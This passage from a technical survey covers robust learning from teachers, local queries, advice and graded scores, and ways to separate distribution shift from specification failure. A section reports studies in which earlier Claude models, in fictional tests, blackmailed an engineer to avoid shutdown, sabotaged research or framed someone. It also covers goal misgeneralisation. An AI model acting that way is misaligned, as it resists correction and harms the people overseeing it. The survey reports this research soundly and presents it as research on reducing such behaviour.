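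This also makes the statistical queries look artificial. A teacher can hardly give the average of $h(x)T(x)$ over $2^{100}$ strings without some calculation. If it estimates the average by labelling a random sample, those labels would already solve the problem, and the student fails only because the teacher passes on the average instead. However, a single wrong label in the equations can lead to the wrong set, while averages are much less sensitive to such errors.

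Part of Ma and Ying's conclusion still holds. If the student did not know that the rule was a parity, the five labels in the table would leave 11 strings undetermined, so $2^{11}=2{,}048$ rules would fit. The student therefore needs both label queries and knowledge of the form of the rule. That knowledge could come from the teacher or from whoever designs the learning algorithm, and the example gives no reason to prefer either source.

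### Random examples and label queries near the data

Gourdeau and her colleagues worked out more generally what a student can learn from different sources of information. They use the error-region definition, so the student's risk is the probability that it disagrees with the teacher somewhere within distance $r$ of a random input, where $r$ is the attacker's budget. Unless stated otherwise, inputs are again strings of $n$ bits, and the attacker may flip up to $r$ bits. Learning counts as efficient if the number of examples and queries grows polynomially in $n$.

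Random examples alone are not enough if the data can have any distribution. Gourdeau proves that, even against an attacker who flips one bit, a student can learn only trivial classes of rules this way, which contain either one rule or two that differ on every input. For example, suppose the teacher reports either the first bit or the second, and the two bits are always equal in the data. Flipping either bit produces a string on which the two possible teachers disagree, so the student's answer there is wrong for one of them. The student's risks relative to the two teachers therefore add up to at least 1, however many examples it has seen.

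Assumptions about the distribution change this. Gourdeau considers distributions in which strings that differ in one bit have probabilities within a fixed factor of each other. Any two parities then disagree on a sizeable share of the data, so the student can identify the teacher's parity exactly from ordinary training examples and is robust at every budget. Ma and Ying's parity is hard to learn from training data because $\mu$ produces only two strings.

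For monotone conjunctions, where the teacher answers 1 if all the positions on its list contain a 1, the same assumption allows efficient robust learning when the budget is of order $\log n$. If the list is short, the student can learn it exactly from the data, and if it is long, an attacker with so few flips can rarely complete it. Faster-growing budgets make efficient learning impossible, even when all strings are equally likely. For example, the budget might be 10, with two possible teachers whose lists each have 20 positions and share none. Each teacher answers 1 on about one string in a million, so there is a 98% chance that both label all of 10,000 random examples 0. But 59% of strings have at least ten ones among the 20 positions on a given list, and the attacker can complete that list with at most ten flips. For at least 59% of inputs, the attacker can therefore reach a string on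 which the two teachers disagree, and a student that can't tell them apart has a risk of at least 29% relative to one of them.

A student can ask for more labels through local membership queries, each of which requests the label of an input within some radius of a training example. Gourdeau and colleagues prove that such queries do not raise the $\log n$ threshold for conjunctions in which the teacher may require some positions to be 1 and others to be 0. When all strings are equally likely, $2^r$ examples and $2^{r-1}$ queries are not enough, whatever the query radius.

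Such a teacher works like a combination lock. Even a student who knows which 20 positions matter faces about a million possible patterns of zeros and ones at those positions. Each string matches exactly one of them, so a query that returns the label 0 rules out only one pattern. An attacker who knows the pattern can complete it in 59% of random strings with at most ten flips, because those strings already match at least half of it.

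The result depends on the class of rules. If the teacher's conjunction is monotone and the student may ask about any string, $n$ queries are enough. The student starts from the all-ones string, which always has the label 1, and sets one bit at a time to 0 to see whether the label changes. With a hundred label queries, the FIND-S student of Diochnos and colleagues would have learned the exact list that it failed to learn from random examples. These queries are not local, because the all-ones string is about 50 flips away from a typical training example. Gourdeau and colleagues leave open whether queries close to the data would help with monotone conjunctions.

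### Local equivalence queries

Gourdeau and colleagues introduced a stronger query, the local equivalence query. The student submits its current rule and a training example $x$. It then receives either confirmation that the rule agrees with the teacher on every input within radius $r_q$ of $x$, or a counterexample from that region. If $r_q$ equals the attacker's budget $r$, robust learning becomes possible for many classes under any distribution.

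To learn a conjunction, the student begins with a list of all $2n$ possible requirements, that each bit be 1 and that each bit be 0. No string can meet them all, so the student answers 0 everywhere. Its list always includes the teacher's requirements, so it can be wrong only by answering 0 where the teacher answers 1. Every counterexample therefore meets all the teacher's requirements, and the student deletes from its list the requirements that the counterexample violates. Each counterexample removes at least one requirement, so there are at most $2n$ counterexamples. Once the student agrees with the teacher around a training example, later deletions preserve that agreement, so the student need not ask about that example again.

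With $m$ training examples, the student needs at most $m+2n$ queries. To have a risk below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough to take

$$m\ge\frac1\varepsilon\Big(\ln|H|+\ln\frac1\delta\Big),$$

where $|H|$ is the number of rules in the class, about $3^n$ for conjunctions. For strings of 100 bits, a risk of 5% and a confidence of 99%, this comes to about 2,290 examples and 2,490 queries. The attacker's budget does not appear in the formula.

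If the query radius is smaller than the attacker's budget, no number of queries is enough. Suppose every data point is the all-zeros string, the attacker can flip three bits, and the student can query only strings within two flips of the data. The teacher could be the monotone conjunction that requires the first three bits to be 1, or the one that requires the first four. Both answer 0 on every string with at most two ones, so no query can separate them. But the attacker can reach $1110\ldots0$, where they disagree, and whichever label the student gives that string, it is wrong with certainty relative to one of them. The same argument applies to any class that contains monotone conjunctions, including linear classifiers. It doesn't apply to parities, because any two of them disagree within one flip of every string. The student's queries in Theorem 3 were all within one flip of the training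 string $00\ldots0$.

A radius larger than necessary can increase the number of queries the student needs. Suppose the teacher's label is the value of one fixed bit in a 1,024-bit string, the data consist of only the all-zeros string, and the attacker can flip one bit. If the student submits the rule "always 0" with a radius of 1, the only possible counterexample is the string with a single 1 at the teacher's position, which identifies the rule. With an unlimited radius, the counterexample may be a string with 512 ones, which leaves 512 candidates. Gourdeau shows that the student may then need $\log_2 n$ queries for $n$ bits, or ten in this case.

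Another problem is that the queries may never end when inputs are continuous. Suppose the teacher's answer changes at one number between 0 and 1 and the student's changes at another. However close the two numbers are, a counterexample can lie between them. Gourdeau and colleagues therefore allow a counterexample only if student and teacher disagree everywhere within distance $\tau$ of it. With $\tau=0.001$, a student that halves the remaining interval after each counterexample makes at most eight mistakes. For linear classifiers in many dimensions, the bound is $B^2/\tau^2$ queries per training example, where $B$ is the maximum length of an input. This is 10,000 when $B=1$ and $\tau=0.01$.

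### Finding one secret string

Gourdeau uses single-point concepts to show how much more an equivalence query can accomplish than a label query. The teacher answers 1 on one secret string and 0 on every other. Suppose every data point is the same string $x$, labeled 0, and the secret string lies within the attacker's budget of $x$. A student that always answers 0 makes no mistakes on the data, but its risk is 1 because the attacker can move $x$ to the secret string.

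With strings of 100 bits and a budget of three flips, the secret string could be any of 166,750 strings, and each label query checks one of them. With a budget of ten flips, there are more than $10^{13}$ candidates. But one local equivalence query is enough to find the secret string, because if the student submits "always 0", the secret string is the only possible counterexample.

An equivalence query shifts the search for a mistake from the student to the teacher. A human teacher can label a picture but cannot check every picture within 8/255 of a photograph to find one that a network gets wrong.

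### Adversarial training as an approximate oracle

In practice, an attack algorithm searches for inputs on which student and teacher disagree. Gourdeau and colleagues observe that an attacker who can generate such inputs could answer local equivalence queries, though imperfectly. They therefore regard using these queries as a form of adversarial training, in which the student learns from inputs that an attack has found near the training data.

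The approximation is good only under certain conditions. An attack can miss a nearby input where student and teacher disagree. Ordinary adversarial training also follows the corrupted-instance definition, without querying the teacher about the altered input, so it approximates a different oracle, which Montasser and colleagues call the Perfect Attack Oracle. The two oracles agree if the margin condition holds.

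When the margin condition fails, the usual attack finds no error in a student that always answers 0, even if the secret string of a single-point concept is within reach. The attack uses the student's gradient, which contains no information about where the teacher's label changes. When the teacher is also a network, as in the experiment by Yang and colleagues (2021), an attack can use both networks' scores to look for disagreement. A human teacher provides no gradient, so one can only generate candidates from the student and ask the teacher to label them.

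### Teachers who answer "I don't know"

All these results assume a teacher who can label every input, but in the 1990s theorists began to study teachers who cannot. Dana Angluin and Donna Slonim analysed a teacher who answers "I don't know" to a random share of membership queries and gives the same reply when asked again. Michael Frazier and colleagues proposed a "consistently ignorant" teacher, whose unknown labels cannot be deduced from the known ones and the form of the rule. Their student has to learn which inputs the teacher cannot label, as well as the labels of the rest. Strong robustness requires less of the student, who may give any answer on the uncertain set.

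The parity example illustrates both kinds of ignorance. If the teacher has no answer for 0010, the student can ask about 1010 instead. The label is 1, and since position 1 counts, position 3 must count too. Scattered gaps therefore require extra queries but don't prevent the student from learning which positions count. If instead the teacher is uncertain about every string with a 1 at position 3, no membership query can reveal whether that position counts, but the student doesn't need to know, because position 3 affects only strings in the uncertain set.

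*Automata Learning with an Incomplete but Inductive Teacher* (Stan, Pommellet and Jacquot, 2026) extends the idea to teachers who know how some of their unknown labels are related. The application is the verification of computer systems, where the student looks for a rule that separates safe states from unsafe ones, and often several rules would do. When the student asks about a state, the teacher answers 1 if every acceptable rule accepts it, 0 if every acceptable rule rejects it, and "don't know" otherwise. The teacher may add facts of the form "if this state is accepted, so is that one". Instead of making an equivalence query, the student asks whether its rule is acceptable. A counterexample can be a single state or a pair of states for which the rule violates such a fact.

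In one example, two tokens start at opposite ends of a track with an even number of positions and move simultaneously in opposite directions. To prove that they never land on the same position, a rule must accept all starting states, reject states from which the tokens would collide at the next step, and accept every state that follows from an accepted one. The rule "the number of positions between the tokens is even" meets these conditions. A collision at the next step requires exactly one position between them, and every move keeps the number even.

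Ma and Ying's definition lets the student give any answers on the uncertain set. Here, the added facts can restrict those answers, because two uncertain states can have a definite relation. A rule that accepts one and rejects the other may be unacceptable, even though either answer would be fine for each state by itself. Similarly, a person who can't tell whether a smudged digit is a 3 or a 5 may still be sure that moving the picture one pixel to the left doesn't change which digit it is.

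### Queries that people cannot interpret

When the teacher is human, most of the queries can fall in the uncertain set. Gourdeau and colleagues cite a 1992 experiment by Baum and Lang in which a learning algorithm generated its own queries about handwritten characters. The images often looked meaningless to the people who had to label them. Most arrays of pixels look like static, so an algorithm that chooses freely among them is likely to produce images that show no character. Parity doesn't have this problem because it is defined for every bit string.

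The experiment is one reason theorists turned to local queries, which stay close to a training example and so are more likely to be recognisable. In the CIFAR-10 study by Bartoldson and colleagues, of the attacked images that fooled the network, only about 17% had no object that was clear to the raters. A student could therefore get usable labels for most of its own failures within the usual budget by asking people about them, though it would first have to find those failures.

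## What a teacher can supply beyond labels

A teacher can describe its rule as well as apply it. Ma and Ying suggest that an active teacher could name the features it uses, the input changes that don't affect its answer, or the form of its rule. A teacher can also add information to each answer, such as a score for every class or a written reason.

| Information | Example | How it enters training |
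|---|---|---|
| Relevant features | Only the first and last inputs count | The designer removes or filters out everything else |
| Invariances | Rotating the picture does not change the label | The designer adds altered copies of the examples or constrains the weights |
| Form of the rule | The rule is linear with whole-number weights | The designer restricts the rules that the student can learn |
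| Graded scores | Cat 0.7, dog 0.3 | The student learns to match the scores instead of one label |
| Reasons | A written explanation of the answer | The explanation becomes part of the text that the student learns to produce |

### A teacher who compares two numbers

In Ma and Ying's first experiment, each input consists of 100 numbers between 0 and 1. The teacher uses only the first and last numbers, and labels the input −1 if $x_1>x_{100}$ and 1 otherwise. The student fits a linear regression, $\hat y=\alpha\cdot x$, to 1,000 uniformly drawn examples of each class and classifies inputs by the sign of $\hat y$.

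Without advice, the student fits all 100 weights. The 98 irrelevant inputs should have weights of zero, but chance correlations in the training set give each of them a small one. An attacker can leave $x_1$ and $x_{100}$ alone, so that the teacher's label stays the same, and move every other input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that works against the student's answer. The answer flips once

$$\varepsilon>\frac{|\alpha\cdot x|}{\sum_{i=2}^{99}|\alpha_i|}.$$

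According to least-squares theory, with 2,000 examples the irrelevant weights average about 0.036 in absolute value, so the sum in the denominator is about 3.5, while the score of a typical input is about 0.6. A step of 0.2 therefore flips the answer on roughly half of all inputs, even if every value must stay between 0 and 1. The irrelevant weights also reduce accuracy, with an error rate of about 5% on ordinary inputs.

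Now suppose the teacher says that only the first and last inputs count. The student drops the others, and the same training data give

$$\hat y=-2.01\,x_1+1.98\,x_{100}.$$

Changes to the other 98 inputs no longer have any effect, but the student's two remaining weights are not quite equal and opposite. For $x_1=0.90$ and $x_{100}=0.91$, the teacher outputs 1, but the student's score is about −0.007, so it outputs −1. These mistakes occur where $x_{100}$ exceeds $x_1$ by less than about 1.5%, which happens for about 0.75% of uniform inputs. An attacker who changes each of the two numbers by at most 0.05 can move about a fifth of all inputs into this region.

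Advice about the form of the rule removes the remaining error. If the student also knows that the teacher's weights are whole numbers, it can round its own to −2 and 2 and agree with the teacher everywhere, provided it answers 1 when the two inputs are equal. This works partly by luck, because if the inputs ran from 0 to 10, the regression would produce weights near −0.2 and 0.2, which would both round to zero.

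### Invariances in the same example

Ma and Ying mention invariances but do not test them. In this problem, using an invariance would work better than rounding. Adding the same amount to $x_1$ and $x_{100}$ never changes the teacher's label. A linear student that uses only these two inputs has the same invariance only if its weights are equal and opposite. It then has a single weight to learn, on the difference $x_{100}-x_1$, and any positive value gives the teacher's rule exactly, whatever units the inputs are in.

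A designer can also teach an invariance through examples, without collecting new labels. Suppose the designer makes 100 copies of each training example, keeps the label and the two relevant inputs, and fills the other 98 positions with fresh random numbers. The student's weights on those 98 inputs shrink by a factor of about ten. An attacker who can set those inputs to any allowed values could flip about 98% of the original student's answers, but only about 17% of the answers from a student trained on the copies.

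Designers commonly add random crops, mirror images and rotations when training on photographs. Yang and colleagues found that these additions brought a student network's neurons closer to those of its teacher network, but did not report the effect on robust accuracy.

However, 200,000 ordinary labelled examples would shrink the stray weights just as much as the copies do. All 100 inputs vary independently in the training data, so the data determine the teacher's rule, and the student is fragile because it has too few examples. The student could even find the two relevant inputs by itself, since in 2,000 examples each has an absolute correlation of about 0.58 with the label, compared with about 0.02 for a typical irrelevant input. The experiment therefore shows that advice can replace a large amount of data, but not that the student needs an active teacher.

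### A texture that gives the class away

In Ma and Ying's second experiment, the student has to tell squares from disks in grey-scale images of 100 by 100 pixels, where the size and position of the shape vary at random. The teacher's labels refer to shape, but in the training data every square also has a fine checkerboard texture, made by lowering every other pixel from 1 to 0.5, and every disk is plain. Shape and texture therefore predict the label equally well, so more such data would not have helped the student.

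A small convolutional network trained on 500 textured squares and 500 plain disks reached almost perfect accuracy on new images of the same kind. Ma and Ying also tested it on plain squares and textured disks. As accuracy on the ordinary images rose towards 100% during training, accuracy on these reversed images fell to about zero, so the network had learned to classify by texture.

Ma and Ying passed on the teacher's advice that only shape counts by replacing each pixel with the brightest value in the 3-by-3 block around it before giving the image to the network. Every such block inside a textured shape contains a fully bright pixel, so the checkerboard disappears, except for a few pixels at the edge. Accuracy on the reversed images was then nearly as high as on ordinary ones.

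Ma and Ying call this step a low-pass filter, but ordinary smoothing might not have worked. Averaging over the same blocks would turn a textured shape into a nearly uniform one at about three-quarters of full brightness, and the network could have used that brightness as a cue. The chosen filter removes exactly the cue that the attack reverses, which the designers knew because they had added it themselves. The filter would not have removed a coarser texture with patches five pixels wide. For a real image classifier, somebody would first have to discover which cues the network uses and the teacher ignores.

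Whether the filter is right also depends on what the teacher means by the labels. A teacher who cared about texture would have given the same labels to the same 1,000 images, but for that teacher the filtered network would be wrong on nearly all the reversed images.

### Asking people which features count

The student can also ask the teacher for such advice. In the first experiment it could ask about each of the 100 inputs, and in the second one question would be enough. Such questions fail for parities, but many rules that people use are not like parities.

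It is hard to phrase questions that a human teacher can answer. A person can say whether the texture of a shape matters, but not whether a particular pattern of faint pixel changes does, and image classifiers rely on many such patterns. A useful question has to refer to something the person can see or name. Ma and Ying point out that people describe such features when they teach others to recognise objects, and argue that human labellers should do the same for models. They leave to future work the design of models that can take in such descriptions directly.

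### Scores instead of labels

A graded score gives more information about each example than a label does, without requiring the teacher to describe anything. If the teacher in the first experiment returned the difference $x_{100}-x_1$ instead of its sign, a hundred examples would generally be enough to calculate all 100 weights exactly by solving linear equations. The 98 irrelevant weights would then be zero, which they were not when the model was trained on 2,000 labels.

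Yang and colleagues used their CIFAR-10 teacher network to compare the two kinds of training. One student learned to match the teacher's ten raw scores for each image, one per class. The other learned only which class the teacher scored highest. Neither student trained on attacked images. The figures below give the share of attacked images on which student and teacher agreed.

| Passes through the data | Trained on scores | Trained on labels |
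|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23.1% | 19.1% |
| 100 | 30.7% | 20.8% |
| 150 | 36.7% | 22.3% |
| 200 | 48.5% | 23.4% |
| 300 | 62.8% | 25.8% |

The advantage of scores grew from 4 points to 37. Label training was still improving at the end, but it gained only about 2 points over the last 100 passes.

The paper contains two other figures for a student trained on scores for 300 passes, 61.7% and 74.4%. The first is close enough to 62.8% that the difference could be ordinary variation. The second comes from the comparison of different attacks, and Yang and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy or give the attack settings for the table above. A weaker attack is the most likely explanation, because the adversarially trained student also does better in that comparison. It reaches 87.6% there after 150 passes, compared with 83.3% where score training reached 61.7%. The discrepancy does not affect the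 advantage of scores over labels, because those two columns of the table come from the same comparison.

The benefit of learning from a teacher's scores may not carry over to human teachers. The student network was built almost exactly like its teacher, so it could match the scores closely. People don't have ten raw scores to report. The nearest substitute is the share of annotators who choose each label, and with ten annotators the standard error of that share can be as large as 16 percentage points. Scores also can't fill every gap in the data. If an input is zero in every example, scores provide no more information about its weight than labels do.

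### Reasons as training data

A teacher's reasons can include the steps between the input and the answer. In the parity problem, suppose the teacher keeps a running count of the ones at positions in its set, and reports with each label whether that count was even or odd after each position in the string. The report changes on half of all strings at a position in the set, and never changes at any other position. A student that can ask only for averages could then find the whole set with one question per position, although it cannot find the set efficiently from the final labels alone.

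*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared training language models on good behaviour alone with training them on good behaviour and the reasons for it. Earlier versions of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, sometimes behaved badly when acting as autonomous agents in fictional test scenarios, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues measured how often models behaved badly in three kinds of scenario, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime. The rate for Claude Sonnet 4 was 22%.

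They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of similar dilemmas in which the assistant did nothing wrong, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then generated new answers with an added instruction, for example to be open about uncertainty and respect rules, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant again did nothing wrong in these answers, but it discussed the values at stake more often, and training on them lowered the rate to about 3%.

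In a third dataset, the user faced the dilemma rather than the model. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and asked the assistant for advice. The assistant gave a considered answer in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why.

| Training data | Size in tokens (word fragments) | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
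| None added | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour with reasoning about values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger dataset | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice dataset worked as well as one 28 times its size, although it resembled the test much less. It also gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit of the model's behaviour. Training on scenarios similar to those in the test generalised less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such scenarios and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data.

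The comparison does not isolate the effect of reasons, because the added instruction could change what the assistant did as well as how it explained itself. In one published example, it plans to document the problem openly and object through the proper channels, which is more than resisting temptation. The last step in making the advice dataset, in which Claude rewrote each answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view, has the same problem. Without this step the rate was 19%, but the rewriting could improve both the advice and the reasoning. The experiments are strong evidence that better answers matter more than additional examples of the right choice, and weaker evidence that the answers are better because of the reasons.

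Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. The stories could explain why a character acted as it did. Training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefit of the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. The researchers are not sure which property of the stories matters, and suggest that any stories about kind and ethical AI might work.

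### How far reasons resemble an active teacher

Like Ma and Ying's active teacher, the advice dataset conveys how to reach an answer, and the benefit extends to situations outside the training data. But Ma and Ying's advice changes what the student can learn. Once a designer has removed 98 inputs from the model, no attack on those inputs can succeed. By contrast, a language model learns to imitate written reasons, and it may learn to produce them without acting on them.

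Kutasov and colleagues looked for this problem. Their experimental models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, so the models had not merely memorised the text. However, the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe. This difference remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, so a model can learn the intended rule without fully adopting it.

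In Ma and Ying's experiments, the teacher has information that the student lacks. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4 drafted and rewrote the answers in the advice dataset and was then trained on them. People supplied the constitution and the instructions for using it. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training the model to do by default the reasoning it could already do when prompted.

The tests also measure average behaviour in a fixed set of scenarios, so a rate of 1% does not establish either strong or attack-relative robustness. Kutasov and colleagues say that their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

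Later assessments of how well such training generalises are mixed. Lindsey (2026), writing for an Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models, reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He adds that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The reasons a model gives may therefore reveal less about what determines its answers.

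Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report better generalisation for narrower goals. They had AI agents search for training methods against ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Each failure already had a public benchmark, so the agents could measure whether a method was an improvement. Lindsey is concerned with a model's character as a whole, for which nobody has a comparable measure.

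### Advice that is wrong or incomplete

Advice restricts what the student can learn, so wrong advice can be worse than none. Suppose the teacher in the first experiment says by mistake that the first and 99th inputs count. The best regression on those two inputs agrees with the teacher only 69% of the time, compared with about 95% for the student that received no advice.

If the teacher doesn't know exactly which inputs are relevant, naming too many does less harm than naming too few. If it knows only that the relevant inputs are somewhere among the first ten and the last ten, the student keeps 18 irrelevant inputs. An attacker with complete control over those 18 could flip about 30% of the student's answers, compared with 98% when the student uses all 100 inputs.

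Graded labels can be wrong as well. Yang and colleagues tested a method that labels attacked images with invented scores. The larger the alteration, the closer the scores are to 10% for each of the ten classes, as if the teacher became unsure, but the teacher's actual scores need not change in this way. Students trained by this method agreed with the teacher on 47% to 52% of attacked images, depending on a setting, while a student trained on attacked images with the teacher's actual scores agreed on 84%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because the invented scores don't match the teacher's confidence.

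Human teachers may also describe their own rule inaccurately, since people recognise objects without knowing exactly how. A second model that stands in for the teacher can add its own errors. Kutasov and colleagues tried selecting training examples with the model that Anthropic used to score answers during training, and this worked even less well than the selection that gave 15%. They believe the scoring model was a poor judge of proper behaviour in these dilemmas.

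Labels can expose some of these mistakes. The student that relies on the first and 99th inputs fits its training data badly, so the designer has a reason to question the advice. But in the experiment with squares and disks, a teacher who said "texture" but meant "shape" would get a student with perfect accuracy on every ordinary test. Advice is most valuable when several rules fit the data equally well, but the data cannot show that the advice is wrong in those cases. To check it, somebody has to construct inputs that the rules label differently, such as a plain square, and ask the teacher to label them.

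## Telling distribution shift from specification failure

A classifier that fails in use may have received inputs that its training data did not cover, or it may have learned its labels exactly when those labels did not match what the teacher wanted. These failures need different remedies, and the wrong remedy can make things worse. We can tell them apart only if we drop the assumption that the recorded labels $L$ equal the intended concept $T$.

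### Learning error and recording error

Let $\nu$ be the distribution of inputs met in use, and let $L(x)$ be the label that the usual annotators would record for $x$, even if $x$ is not in the dataset. If the student's answer differs from the teacher's label, the recorded label can't match both, so it differs from at least one of them. The probability that at least one of two events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

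$$\mathbb{P}_\nu(S\ne T)\le \mathbb{P}_\nu(S\ne L)+\mathbb{P}_\nu(L\ne T).$$

All three probabilities count only inputs to which the teacher gives a definite label.

The term $\mathbb{P}_\nu(S\ne L)$ is the learning error, which is how often the student departs from what the annotators would write. The term $\mathbb{P}_\nu(L\ne T)$ is the recording error, which is how often the annotators would write something the teacher did not intend. Distribution shift enters through the learning error:

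$$\mathbb{P}_\nu(S\ne L)=\mathbb{P}_\mu(S\ne L)+\big[\mathbb{P}_\nu(S\ne L)-\mathbb{P}_\mu(S\ne L)\big].$$

An ordinary test set measures only $\mathbb{P}_\mu(S\ne L)$, and the bracketed term is what the shift adds. A test that relies on recorded labels cannot measure the recording error, because it does not use $T$.

The bound can be loose because the two errors can cancel. With two labels, a student that contradicts a wrong record is right, and therefore

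$$\mathbb{P}_\nu(S\ne T)=\mathbb{P}_\nu(S\ne L)+\mathbb{P}_\nu(L\ne T)-2\,\mathbb{P}_\nu(S\ne L\text{ and }L\ne T).$$

### Four equally likely inputs

Ma and Ying's experiment with squares and disks can be reduced to four inputs: textured squares, plain squares, textured disks and plain disks. All four are equally common in deployment. As before, the training data contain only textured squares and plain disks, the teacher's labels refer to shape, and the student has learned to classify by texture.

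| Input | Intended label | Student's answer | Record if annotators follow shape | Record if annotators follow texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textured square (in training) | square | square | square | square |
| Plain disk (in training) | disk | disk | disk | disk |
| Plain square | square | disk | square | disk |
| Textured disk | disk | square | disk | square |

The student is wrong on half of the inputs whichever rule the annotators follow. This is all learning error if they follow shape, and all recording error if they follow texture. The training set is identical in both cases, so no analysis of it can tell them apart. Checking the training labels doesn't help either, because all of them are correct.

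Suppose the developer collects more labels from $\nu$. If the annotators follow shape, they will label a plain square "square", and a student retrained on such examples can no longer rely on texture. If they follow texture, their labels will match every answer the student already gives. On a test using those labels, this student would score 100%, while a student that follows shape and is always right would score 50%. Retraining the second student on those labels would teach it to follow texture instead.

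Asking more annotators about each input helps only if most of them don't make the same mistake. If 30% of annotators, chosen at random for each input, follow texture, the majority of 101 annotators will almost always give the intended label. If 60% do, the majority will give the wrong label about 98% of the time.

### What changed between training and use

Failures can be sorted by asking what differs between the situation in which the student did well and the one in which it fails.

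| What changed | In symbols | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs | $\nu\ne\mu$ | Snow, rare in the training photographs, is common in use | Labelled examples from $\nu$ |
| The teacher's rule | $T$ in use differs from $T$ in training | A mail provider decides that newsletters now count as spam | New labels for old examples |
| The recording of labels | $L\ne T$ | Annotators follow texture when the teacher means shape | New instructions, more time or other annotators |
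| Only the student's choice of rule | Several rules fit the data | Of two networks trained from different random starts, one follows shape and the other texture | Examples on which the rules differ, or advice from the teacher |

More than one row can apply. When the annotators label by shape, the texture student fails both because the inputs changed and because it learned a rule that differs from theirs on the new inputs. A student that had learned to use shape would have made no mistakes on the same inputs.

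A change in the inputs can also raise a classifier's error rate by itself. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 20% of snowy photographs and 1% of others, and snow appears in 1% of the training distribution. Its error rate on that distribution is 1.2%. If half of the photographs in use show snow, its error rate rises to 10.5%, even though it still gives the same answer for each photograph. A developer could have predicted this by splitting the original test set by weather. Splitting the test set could not have revealed the texture student's errors, because its test set contained no plain squares.

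Whether a change is in the inputs or in the teacher's rule can depend on what counts as the input. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical assistant that learned before the Covid-19 pandemic to book restaurants when Alice wants to see her friends. During the pandemic, she prefers video calls. If the input is only her request, the same input now has a different correct answer, so her rule has changed. If the input also includes the state of the world, her rule is the same and the inputs are new.

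### A diagnostic procedure and its limits

The decomposition suggests a procedure:

1. Draw inputs from use at random and note the student's answers.
2. Ask the usual annotators to label them under the usual conditions, which gives $L$.
3. Ask the teacher, or people who know the purpose of the labels, to label the same inputs with as much time and information as they need, and without seeing the other answers. This gives an estimate of $T$.
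4. Where $S$ and $L$ differ, check whether the student made the same kind of mistake on held-out training inputs, and retrain it from other random starts. Where $L$ and $T$ differ, ask the teacher to relabel some old examples, to find out whether the teacher's rule has changed or the record was always wrong.

Step 3 takes the most effort, especially when conflicts are rare. In the four-input example, five random inputs would include at least one conflict between shape and texture 97% of the time. If only 1% of inputs in use revealed the conflict, the developer would need about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing one. Choosing inputs on which several students disagree can reduce the number needed. But if all the students have learned texture, they will give the same wrong answers.

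The teacher's careful answers are also a record and can contain mistakes, so the procedure compares a less careful record with a better one. If there is an attacker, the diagnosis may stop applying once the developer retrains the student, because the attacker will then look for different inputs.

### Where familiar ideas fit

Statisticians call a change in the inputs covariate shift if the labelling rule stays the same, and they call a change in the rule concept shift. Underspecification means that several rules fit the training data about equally well. Shortcut learning occurs when training selects one of those rules, such as classifying by texture, and it stops working on other data. Underspecification and shortcut learning both concern the learning error.

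Goal misgeneralisation is a narrower idea that covers only systems that remain competent. Shah and colleagues say it occurs when a model could do what its designers intended in the new setting, but behaves as though it were pursuing some other goal. By "could" they mean that a little further training or prompting would be enough. The best-known case comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which an agent learned to play a video game called CoinRun with the coin always at the end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles but ran to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin.

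Shah and colleagues add several cases in which the feedback was correct throughout training. In one, an agent earned points for apples, lost points when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step games, it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields it no longer needed. An agent trained on 100-step games met situations without monsters and behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step games. More varied training worked here because the reward remained correct in the new situations, just as annotators who label by shape still label plain squares correctly.

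In another case, the researchers gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions, each with two unknown variables whose values the model had to request. When asked to evaluate 6 + 2, Gopher replied, "What's 6?" It had learned to ask at least one question before answering.

Competence is hard to judge from failures alone. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) called the evidence for goal misgeneralisation weak at the time, partly because researchers often couldn't distinguish it from a loss of capability. The distinction affects how to fix the failure. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives the example of an agent that plans with a world model and a biased reward model. Improving the world model would make the agent pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

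Inverse reward design treats the stated reward as evidence about the intended one, reliable only in the situations the designer had in mind. In the four-input example, a student using this method would keep both shape and texture as possibilities and ask for help with plain squares and textured disks. Shah and colleagues discuss a similar method, in which a system keeps every rule that fits and defers to people where the rules disagree. They warn that it may defer too often, and here it would defer on half of all inputs. If the annotators it asks follow texture, they will give it the wrong label every time.

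### Where researchers draw the line

Safety researchers often divide problems into specification and robustness, or into outer and inner misalignment. Following Ortega and colleagues, Shah and colleagues distinguish what the designers have in mind, the objective they use to build the system, and the objective that best describes its behaviour. These correspond to $T$, $L$ and $S$. A difference between $T$ and $L$ is a specification failure, or outer misalignment. A difference between $S$ and $L$ is a robustness failure, which Shah and colleagues call inner misalignment if the system remains competent.

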